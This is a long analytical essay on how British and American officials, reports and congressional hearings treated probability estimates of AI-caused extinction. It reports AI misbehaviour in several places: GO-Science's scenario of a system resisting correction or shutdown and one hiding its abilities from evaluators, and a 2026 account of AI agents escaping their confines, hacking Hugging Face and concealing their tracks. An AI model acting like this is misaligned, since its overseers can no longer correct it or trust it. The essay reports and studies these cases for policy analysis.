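The lowest bands of these scales are poorly suited to a risk like extinction. "Remote chance", a phrase that a House of Lords committee later used in its report on AI, covers both 1 in 20 and 1 in a million. The American scale starts at 1 percent and has no phrase for anything lower. These problems matter little when analysts are estimating whether an army will invade next month, because few decisions depend on whether the chance is 1 percent or 0.01 percent. But a decision about whether to spend heavily on preventing extinction could easily depend on that difference.

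British analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement, separately from its likelihood, as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complex and volatile the subject is. So an analyst with poor evidence could still write, "There is a remote chance that AI causes human extinction this century (low confidence)." Newspapers might quote the likelihood and leave out the confidence rating. But the rating removes a common excuse for giving no likelihood at all, which is that the evidence is poor.

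### The British papers of October 2023

The report that accompanied Sunak's speech had three parts, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. One of them, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments and called the overall risk "significant". It looked only about two years ahead, so it left out most of what worries people who estimate the chance of extinction this century.

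Of the official assessments, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* deals most directly with extinction. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the paper, which is labelled as not being government policy. GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The paper lists Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis as contributors, both of whom had signed the statement on AI extinction risk that May. GO-Science concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but "many experts see this as highly unlikely".

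GO-Science included the probability yardstick at the end of the same paper, and on it "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 percent. If the phrase is read that way, the British government's scientists reported in October 2023 that many experts put the risk at two to four times the AI Impacts median.

GO-Science almost certainly did not mean "highly unlikely" in the yardstick's sense. Later in the paper, it describes what seems to be the same opinion as "very low likelihood", which is not a yardstick phrase, and it was summarising other people's views rather than making its own judgement. Its definition of existential risk also includes societal collapse, which is presumably likelier than extinction, so the literal reading is less absurd than it first looks. But elsewhere in the paper GO-Science used "highly likely" and "almost certain" in what appears to be the official sense, so a minister who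 looked up "highly unlikely" would have got the wrong number. Under the UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards*, intelligence analysts should explain any probability wording that is not on the yardstick, and GO-Science would have done well to follow the same rule. Newspapers added to the confusion. City AM's *No10*, for example, attributed the "highly unlikely" judgement to experts inside GO-Science.

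GO-Science knew about the extinction estimates. Its notes cite the 2022 AI Impacts survey, whose median estimate was 5 percent, and twice cite an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questioning whether half of AI researchers really see a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone. Yet the text gives no probability of extinction. It does report that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates ranging from 2040 to 2068 for when human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing.

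The paper also notes that such surveys use different questions and definitions, and can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. GO-Science called quantitative forecasting in general "a limited tool", because it relies on assumptions about the future and often draws on a narrow pool of expertise. These problems apply to forecasts of dates as much as to forecasts of extinction, but GO-Science included the dates and left out the extinction estimates. One could defend this choice by arguing that AI researchers know more about the progress of their own field than about how a species dies out, but GO-Science did not make that argument.

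This is closer to a reasoned rejection than anything the political leaders said in public, because someone could check the faults and argue back. It falls short because GO-Science directed its criticism at forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and never said that this was why it gave no figure for extinction. It certainly did not round the risk to zero, since it spent about ten paragraphs on how such a disaster might happen. An AI system would first have to control something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and then defeat attempts to stop it. GO-Science described three routes:

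- A highly autonomous system pursues a goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or being switched off.
- One company's model comes to control many critical systems, or underlies the models that control them, and they fail in unexpected ways.
- People hand over critical systems to AI that they do not fully understand, until they can no longer do without it.

GO-Science described the mechanisms that Tim van Erven had found lacking in the AI Impacts survey, but did not estimate their probabilities. Only the first mechanism requires a machine that resists its operators.

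The UK government's scientists also asked whether AI companies believe what they say, a question Sunak did not address. They noted that many of those who think artificial general intelligence is near have a commercial interest in it, and judged it "highly likely" that such incentives influence what industry figures say in public and in private. Those incentives are a sensible reason to discount a chief executive's estimate.

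GO-Science also made a weaker argument. Like the White House official who briefed reporters in May 2023, it reasoned that reducing today's harms is good preparation for some later ones. It added that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear present ones "would be inefficient". That may be true, but it depends on how likely and how bad the future risks are, and GO-Science had not estimated their likelihood.

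The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, covers loss of control at greater length. It says that "many experts" think the likelihood is very low, and in the next sentence that "many experts" are concerned that permanent and catastrophic loss of control is a real possibility. A note names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, as members of the second group and quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement. The discussion of loss of control contains no percentage.

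A reader cannot tell from this whether the experts split 90 to 10 or evenly, but even a flawed survey can help answer that. The two groups also do not necessarily disagree, just as Vestager and von der Leyen did not.

The discussion paper avoids the problem by concluding that these risks require further research "regardless of likelihood". This works for research, since finding out more is a reasonable response to not knowing. For more demanding measures, the reasoning has the same gap as Sunak's argument, because it doesn't indicate how much to do.

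### Scenarios in place of probabilities

GO-Science had a way to plan without assigning probabilities. For the 2023 paper, it wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 and told readers that "scenarios are not predictions". In one, a company launches a system that it calls artificial general intelligence. Evaluators cannot be sure whether the system is hiding its abilities because it recognises that they are testing it, and governments have to ask how to prevent existential risks once society depends on the system. In another, AI disappoints and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing.

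The Government Office for Science says in *AI Scenarios 2030*, a successor published in 2026, that officials across government have used the first set of scenarios widely. A sceptic and a pessimist can test the same policy against all five futures without first agreeing on p(doom). But the scenarios do not help a department decide how much to spend preparing for each future, and one with a 1 percent chance takes up as many pages as one with a 40 percent chance.

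The wording on extreme risk has become firmer since 2023. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, one of the key findings in 2026 was that AI could "cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Saying that AI could do this sounds stronger than saying that nobody can rule it out, though the two claims are logically almost the same. The yardstick guidance warns analysts against this kind of sentence, giving the example "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which hints at a judgement without making clear what it is.

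### Reports for two American departments

The US Congress asked for an official assessment before the extinction statement was published. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The law defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). This definition is narrower than GO-Science's because it excludes a collapse that people survive.

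The Department of Homeland Security commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) from a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for it. The report covers AI and five older dangers, and its summary includes statements about likelihood.

| Danger | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years |
| Supervolcano eruption | 0.0067% a year, or once in about 15,000 years |
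| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to more than 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" |

The figures for asteroids and volcanoes come from geology and astronomy. AI has no comparable source of data, and Willis and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling for it. Nuclear war is a better comparison. Its probability cannot be estimated from a geological record either, so the summary gives the range of published estimates, from almost zero to more than 80 percent. It could have done the same for AI, where answers to the AI Impacts survey ran from 0 to 100 percent. Such a range is close to useless for planning, but Congress would at least have learned from it that many researchers do not consider the risk negligible. The summary also has no figure for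 pandemics, so AI was not singled out.

The choice was deliberate, as the full report has a section titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". "Deep uncertainty" is a technical term for situations in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities. Robert Lempert, who worked on the report, is one of the best-known advocates of dealing with such situations by looking for policies that do tolerably well in many different futures. This approach gives a good reason not to base a policy on a 5 percent estimate, but a weaker reason not to report the estimate, because decision-makers who look for robust policies still have to decide which futures are worth including.

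The summary also mentions human extinction for asteroids and nuclear war but not for AI, although the law's definition was about extinction. It says AI could amplify other catastrophic risks, destabilise economies and infrastructure, and "potentially result in human disempowerment". The AI Impacts questions covered both extinction and disempowerment.

Willis and colleagues are bolder in listing options for managing AI risk than in discussing its likelihood. One option is to pause AI development "until safety protocols are established". They list no options for recovering from an AI catastrophe, because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. Their recommendations are more cautious. They favour research to reduce the uncertainty, and plans for those risks that have adequate evidence behind them. AI would not meet that standard now, and might not for a long time, since the most convincing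 evidence that it can cause a global catastrophe would come only from such a catastrophe. They partly address this problem by also recommending that governments adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve. The department did not have to accept any of the recommendations, since the findings do not necessarily represent its official opinion.

The State Department got a much more alarming report in early 2024 from Gladstone AI, a small company that advises on AI security risks. According to the news story *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people over more than a year, including executives of leading AI companies and national security officials. Gladstone warned of "catastrophic" risks and said the government was running out of time.

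Gladstone reportedly also asked people at the leading laboratories for the chance of an AI incident with global and irreversible effects in 2024, and got informal answers between 4 and 20 percent. Such an incident would not have to cause extinction, and the people who answered were not a random sample. Their estimates also cover only a single year. A 4 percent risk repeated every year would add up to about 98 percent over a century, far above nearly every estimate of extinction risk. No such incident happened in 2024, which is weak evidence against the 4 percent estimate and somewhat stronger evidence against the 20 percent one.

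The contract shows that somebody in the State Department thought the subject worth paying for, but commissioning the report did not commit the department to Gladstone's conclusions. Gladstone's findings also show that officials could get percentages if they asked for them.

Governments have also sponsored the International AI Safety Report, a joint assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit and that Bengio chairs. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This is clearer than two groups of "many experts" because it includes a middle position, but it leaves out how many experts hold each view and what "modest" means.

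### The National Risk Register and the five-year window

The British government's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, sorts dangers such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks into five bands of likelihood: below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. The percentage is the chance that a reasonable worst case happens within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts.

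The 2025 register has no entry for human extinction or for loss of control over AI. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning one that weakens a country over time, and covers such risks separately in its 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis. The government does not assign chronic risks to any of the five bands. This approach fits disinformation, job losses and GO-Science's third route, in which people slowly become dependent on AI, but it does not fit a system that escapes control in a week.

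Improbability would not have been a good reason to leave extinction out. In an older version of the classified assessment, a hazard needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. To compare an extinction estimate with that threshold, one has to convert it to five years. Suppose that the chance is the same every year and that the total over a century is 5 percent. The chance of getting through the century is then 0.95, and the chance of getting through five years is 0.95 to the power of 5/100, or about 0.9974. That leaves a risk of 0.26 percent, about 50 times the old threshold. The same method gives these results for other horizons, with Hinton's estimate of 10 percent within a decade for comparison:

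| Estimate, spread evenly | One year | Two years | Five years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% over a century | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.26% | 1.5% |
| 10% over a decade | 1.0% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 27% |

On the register's five-year scale, a 5 percent chance over a century falls in the second-lowest band, while a 10 percent chance over a decade falls in the second-highest, the same band as a pandemic in the 2023 register. Converted to five years, the 10 percent estimate is only a tenth of a percentage point above that band's lower limit. Both estimates are a "remote chance" on the intelligence yardstick, even though one five-year probability is 20 times the other.

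How officials classify the danger also matters. They would use the five-year horizon for a machine that escapes control by accident. If a terrorist directed the machine, they would have to use the two-year horizon for malicious acts, and each estimate would drop by one band. The top level of the register's harm scale begins at just over 1,000 deaths, so extinction would get the same impact score as a very bad flood.

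Officials had a more defensible reason than improbability for leaving AI extinction out of the register. A later version of the assessment's rules let them exclude a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it, and RAND's description of the evidence on AI would meet that condition. Excluding a risk for that reason doesn't imply that it is small, but readers who notice only that AI extinction is missing could easily conclude that officials judged the chance to be tiny.

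Spreading the risk evenly over time makes sense for a supervolcano, which is about as likely to erupt this year as in 2080. It is doubtful for AI, because the systems' abilities, uses and safeguards all change within a few years. Three researchers could give the same answer in the AI Impacts survey, 5 percent for the next century, and still disagree about the next five years. The first spreads the risk evenly and gets 0.26 percent for that period. The second thinks all the risk falls within the next 20 years, after which humanity will either have lost control or learned how to keep it, and gets about 1.3 percent, which is one band higher. The third thinks dangerous systems are at least 20 years away, so the five-year chance is practically zero and there would be no reason to include it in the register.

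The horizon also affects how much warning a government gets. If the third researcher is right and the danger begins in 2046, a five-year register would first show it in 2041. Five years may be enough to build flood defences or stockpile vaccines, but it may not be enough to negotiate a treaty on AI with China or solve a technical problem that researchers have already been working on for years. RAND's 30-year horizon would include the danger from the start, but its assessment gives no number for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

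## Hearings and statements in the US Congress

Members of Congress have less excuse for omitting a probability than ministers giving speeches or civil servants writing risk assessments, because at hearings they can question witnesses who would probably give a figure if asked. A hearing transcript can also show what a speech may not, such as whether members heard a probability, asked where it came from, or said what should follow from it. In 2023, senators discussed threats to humanity's existence at two public hearings, but the Senate majority leader asked experts in turn for percentages at a closed meeting.

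### Altman's worst fear

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened by playing an AI imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. According to the committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he went on to call the loss of huge numbers of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare".

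Blumenthal returned to the subject of jobs when he questioned Altman. He quoted Altman as calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," and asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was.

The line is hard to read as a remark about employment, because it is about human survival. Altman didn't correct him. He predicted that the jobs of the future would be better and described GPT-4, his company's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery talked about IBM's training courses. Marcus objected that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

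Given another chance to answer, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him and passed the questioning to Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, who asked whether language models could be used to sway elections.

Blumenthal came close to treating a small chance of extinction as zero. He raised the end of humanity himself, then replaced it with unemployment without arguing that extinction was unlikely. But Altman deserves at least half the blame, because a senator who depends on experts can't easily pursue a danger that the expert testifying won't name. Altman had two opportunities to explain what he had meant, and his eventual answer was vague enough to describe a large data leak about as well as extinction.

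A percentage would have helped, because Altman ranked AI above other threats without saying how likely any of them was. AI could be the greatest threat to humanity's existence with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, if every other threat were less likely to do so. The 5 percent median from the 2022 AI Impacts survey was already public, but neither Blumenthal nor any of the witnesses mentioned it in this exchange.

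The senators took regulation seriously. Altman proposed that the government license and test models above a capability threshold, and he supported an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Marcus wanted a new cabinet-level organisation. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He and Blumenthal both said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Senators were therefore willing to discuss licensing AI, which many people would consider drastic, because of social media's record alone.

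### From extinction to the next election

At the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July, eight weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, Blumenthal no longer reinterpreted warnings of extinction as being about something else. In the transcript, also titled *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he credits the witnesses with "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers, including "potentially even human extinction". He said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency that would both write rules and fund research on countermeasures to "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios", such as an AI system that resists being turned off.

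In his opening statement, Blumenthal named the danger, said what he wanted to do about it and connected the two, which most of the leaders did not do in their speeches. Making a statement falls short of acting on the estimate, but a subcommittee chair cannot create an agency alone. A few minutes later, he said that "the dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs". Speakers normally use "not just" to move from a lesser thing to a greater one, so job loss, his biggest nightmare in May, evidently still rivalled extinction among his concerns in July.

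The witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has worked for years on how people can keep control of machines more capable than they are. None of them gave a probability of extinction in his opening statement.

Amodei's written testimony divided the risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term ones, with threats to humanity from autonomous models in the long-term group. He used his speaking time for the medium-term risks because they combined "imminence and severity". In two to three years, he said, AI systems might be able to supply the knowledge most people lack to make biological weapons. This was a sensible choice for an audience that wanted something to legislate about, since the forecast included a date and a mechanism. It was also much narrower than his best-known estimate, a 10 to 25 percent chance of AI going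 catastrophically wrong in general.

Bengio mentioned loss of control of superhuman AI. He said that he and other leading researchers now thought human-level AI could be a few years or decades away, and he asked for at least as much investment in safety as the world was putting into making AI more capable. As he remembered it, Altman had also said that things could go "terribly wrong". Russell quoted Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control, and said humanity had treated it like an email from approaching aliens, answered with an out-of-office message. He estimated the value of human-level AI at 14 quadrillion dollars or more, but the senators were given no numerical estimate of the danger.

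After this, Blumenthal's first question was about threats to the 2024 election. He remarked that nothing focuses the attention of Congress better than an election, and the three witnesses talked about deepfakes, watermarks and disinformation. Hawley then asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had reported as at least 10 percent of the company for 300 million dollars. In his opening remarks, Hawley had listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. His "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations control AI and behave like governments.

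A senator who worried more about the election than about extinction could still think extinction was possible. The election was just over 15 months away, and somebody was almost certain to use AI to deceive voters. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century comes to about 0.3 percent during a six-year Senate term. A senator who judged dangers only by their likelihood during that term would always put deepfakes first, and would repeat Vestager's mistake of ignoring the size of the harm.

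Senators also ask questions with an audience in mind. In both hearings they had seven minutes a round, and afterwards their offices told voters which topics had mattered. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, puts election security first. For the same hearing, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, lists Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. In May, Hawley's office had led with elections and company liability in *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). These summaries are good evidence of what the two senators thought their voters cared about, but poor evidence of what worried the senators themselves.

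The choice of witnesses matters at least as much. Amodei and Bengio had signed the extinction statement, and Russell researches loss of control of machines, so extinction was bound to come up. Three other experts could have focused on copyright instead. Only five senators were recorded as present, and extinction was discussed because the people who chose the witnesses wanted it to be, so the transcript can't show how Congress as a whole would have reacted.

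### A regulator's 15 percent

In November 2023, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, put her p(doom) at 15 percent, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a March 2024 article scornful of such talk. She was a guest that month on the technology podcast Hard Fork. The New York Times' *Personalized GPTs Are Here* (2023), the listing for the 10 November episode, describes a conversation about her approach to regulating AI and whether her tactics against big technology companies were working.

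Khan's figure of 15 percent was three times the AI Impacts median, and she had legal powers over the companies concerned. But people on podcasts answer this question off the cuff, and her agency's job was to stop monopolies and deceptive business practices. Even if she had thought hard about the figure, the FTC had no obvious way to act on it. Her answer is best classed as rhetorical uptake, though she could hardly be expected to use powers that Congress had not given her.

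### Seventeen people with thirty seconds each

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. In 2023 he organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. The eighth, on 6 December, was called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

Gabby Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, written for the website Tech Policy Press, reconstructed what happened from interviews with participants. Schumer began by asking all seventeen participants to give their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) in thirty seconds or less. Some found it surreal to hear this in the Senate. The question is not in his prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), in which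 he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" of what guardrails, "if any", the country needed.

Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the risk somewhere in the double digits but told Miller that he saw little use in a more exact figure. He said the odds of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) and Russian roulette (about 17 percent) were "all unacceptably high". His argument works for any decision that would be the same at 17 percent as at 50, which might include a ban on the most dangerous kinds of development. It works less well for a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent.

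Russell refused to answer. He said the threat of doom "is not a probability, it's a decision problem", since people are deciding what will happen, not forecasting it like the weather. He had a point, because the chance of disaster depends partly on what Congress does, so experts estimating p(doom) must also predict how senators will act. Schumer could instead have asked for the chance if Congress passed no laws on AI and the chance if it required companies to get a licence. The difference would have been more useful for deciding whether to legislate than any single figure, though nobody could work it out in thirty seconds.

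Several people answered zero. Russell, who has strong views on the subject, recalled that they were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI, which he found disappointing. His is only one participant's account, and the pattern can't be quite so neat across the industry, since Altman and Amodei both signed the extinction statement while running AI companies. Zero is also a strange answer, because a forecaster who gives it is claiming that no possible evidence could change their mind. Even "remote chance", the lowest band of the British yardstick, starts above zero.

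Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, gave a reasoned sceptical answer, which the politicians had not. She told Miller that her p(doom) was in the same range as for other "hypothetical, but yet unproven, risks", such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. In her written evidence, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023), she described claims that AI developers are playing God as misleading.

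Her comparison has a weakness, because physicists had good evidence against the fear about black holes, and there is no similar evidence that superintelligence is harmless. Cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator can produce have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that general AI systems are different from earlier technologies and that the approach of the last fifty years won't work for them. Russell complained that many in the room denied the risk, but nobody claimed to know how to keep such machines under control.

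Senator Young heard answers at the meeting that ranged from zero to double digits, and he neither picked one nor dismissed them all. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, he told reporters afterward that it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", but that there were many gradations in between. He wanted a vocabulary for them and "a methodology for measuring the different risk levels".

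Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, said that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, "is key to decreasing existential risk", and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. He also said that "we must create and enforce guardrails", dropping the "if any" from his opening remarks. Both statements were prepared texts and he may have brought both into the room, so the change may not reflect anything he heard there. Neither statement gives a numerical estimate of the risk.

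The forum was better suited to honest answers than a public hearing, since nobody was performing for cameras, but it left the public less informed. Seventeen experts, including outright sceptics, answered the same question within a few minutes, and the public has only what some of them later told journalists. Besides the four hosts, only two senators attended any of the session, so at most six of the hundred heard the answers.

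The four hosts included Young's wish in the AI policy roadmap they published in May 2024. The roadmap asked Senate committees to define artificial general intelligence, work out how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and base policy on the results. It included no estimate of its own.

### Was 20 percent an exaggeration?

Almost two and a half years after the forum, a senator chairing a public hearing asked expert witnesses whether the 10 to 20 percent quoted by researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton might be an exaggeration. *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* (2026) describes the exchange on Citizen Portal, a website that publishes AI-written summaries of government meetings. "No. They're not exaggerating it," one witness answered. He thought the risk "that we basically end civilization as we know it" was probably a lot higher than 20 percent.

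This was almost certainly not a hearing of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, although Citizen Portal lists it as one. The speakers and date match a panel discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held on 29 April 2026, and the site files another summary, *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), under the same committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes an event of about 75 minutes, livestreamed from the Capitol, with Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and, over the internet, two scholars from Beijing. The speaker who gave a figure above 20 percent was probably Tegmark, since Citizen Portal elsewhere attributes much the same view to him.

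At a committee hearing, the other party can normally invite a witness, and its members can question everyone who testifies. At the panel, Sanders was the host and asked the questions, and his guests agreed with him. Krueger later told the Los Angeles Times that "we need to stop AI now". The question about exaggeration would have been a real test if Sanders had invited Omaar or one of the people who had given Schumer an estimate of zero. The only recorded resistance came from outside the panel. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders, but their objection was that he had invited scientists from China.

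The witness supported his figure with a paper that his team had recently published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. This deserved a follow-up question, because no experiment can measure how often civilisation ends. The paper can have supplied at most part of the argument, and the rest must have been judgement. Sanders had asked about a threat to the human race, but the witness answered about the end of "civilization as we know it", which could leave billions of people alive.

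Unlike Blumenthal in May 2023, Sanders said the percentage aloud and asked whether it was right. He also called for international cooperation, and by September he was promising a ban on superintelligence.

Members were also uneasy in less public settings. On 16 April, two weeks before the panel, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI that "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article republished by Representative Min's office. The article lists a wide range of worries. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive government data. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about AI-made pornography that uses real people's likenesses. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system with moral objections might stop American forces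 from killing the enemy, which would be a different kind of loss of control from the one Bengio has in mind.

### Coxon's resignation and the summer before it

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In his warning, he gave the end of the decade as a deadline but did not give a probability. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the probability at more than 10 percent within ten years. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article combined the two into a chance of more than 10 percent "this decade", which neither man had claimed.

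Members of both parties responded within days. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously", The Indian Express reports. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, went on the television programme "The View" and pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the situation an emergency and demanded hearings, and Sanders said that the people building AI now admitted it could threaten the future of humanity.

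In their quoted replies, none of the members repeated Hubinger's number or asked how he arrived at it. They were responding to insiders' fear, which insiders had been voicing since 2023.

| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates in circulation | 5% median among AI researchers; 15% from Khan | More than 10% within a decade from Hubinger |
| Warnings from inside the companies | Altman and Amodei sign the extinction statement | Coxon resigns; Hubinger supports him |
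| Companies' requests for rules | Altman proposes licences and testing | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety requirements |
| Examples of AI misbehaving | Chatbots give false or harmful answers | About 700 AI agents hack another company |

The bottom row shows the greatest change. To alarm the senators in May 2023, Marcus had to rely on a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and another that told a user posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents. It is hard to see how either product could lead to human extinction. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their confines, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and, as Sanger and Volz put it, appeared to conspire to hide their tracks. Nobody died, but machines had acted together against their operators' wishes, which until then had mostly been a scenario in papers such as those of the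 Government Office for Science.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who sits on several AI and cybersecurity subcommittees, based his warning on the Hugging Face hack rather than on a probability estimate. He told Sanger and Volz that the hack was "a real warning sign" of what could happen if nobody dealt with the risks.

The timing of the proposals also suggests that Coxon and Hubinger were not their main cause. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, had said in July that the bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would cover "catastrophic risks". Six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. The resignation made more members speak up, but they pointed to legislation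 that was already under way.

The hack can't fully explain lawmakers' reaction either. Sanger and Volz report that until the week of Coxon's announcement, many lawmakers thought of AI mainly in connection with data centres, which voters disliked and which had become an issue in the midterm elections. If the hack alone had been enough, those members would have reacted to it earlier. Most likely each event made the other more persuasive, because after the hack Coxon's warning no longer sounded like science fiction, and his resignation, unlike a survey estimate, gave journalists a reason to ask every politician about it in the same week.

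Hubinger's shorter time frame should also have mattered. If the risk is spread evenly, more than 10 percent in a decade means more than 6 percent during a six-year Senate term, about twenty times the figure for a 5 percent risk spread over a century. That makes the risk a current concern for a politician who plans one term ahead. But none of the quoted replies mentions the time frame, so there is no sign that anyone in Congress made this calculation.

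The clearest attempt to discredit the warning came from outside Congress. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told Fox News that it was a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" and bring about heavy regulation, Sanger and Volz report. His claim gives a reason to discount the estimate, but it is less convincing when applied to a man who had just quit, and it cannot explain why thousands of researchers elsewhere had given AI Impacts similar numbers. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, gave a simpler explanation. He said people build something they think could kill everyone because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise get there first.

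Alarm didn't necessarily lead to hearings. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, pointed out that the Senate's commerce and technology committee, chaired by Cruz, had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and was giving priority to a bill on college sports. Sanders arranged an hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The briefing was private, like Schumer's forum, so the public cannot check whether any senator asked Hinton how he arrived at his 10 percent estimate.

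## Inquiries and debates in the UK Parliament

When a committee of the UK Parliament finishes an inquiry, it publishes its reasoning, and ministers are expected to reply in writing. Readers can therefore follow a question from the evidence to the official answer more easily than in the US Congress.

### Seven paragraphs on existential risk

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* in 2024 after an inquiry into the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and looked three years ahead. The report discusses existential risk in paragraphs 149 to 155.

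The committee first described how AI might cause human extinction. People could gradually hand control to systems they don't understand, or an AI system could pursue goals that harm them. To illustrate the scale, the committee cited estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths in a nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion in a biological extinction event.

The committee noted that no existing system could do this and that experts disagreed about how likely it was in the long term. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the language model company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, who had testified to the US Senate in July 2023, called them "a piece of the puzzle". He thought they still could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix that.

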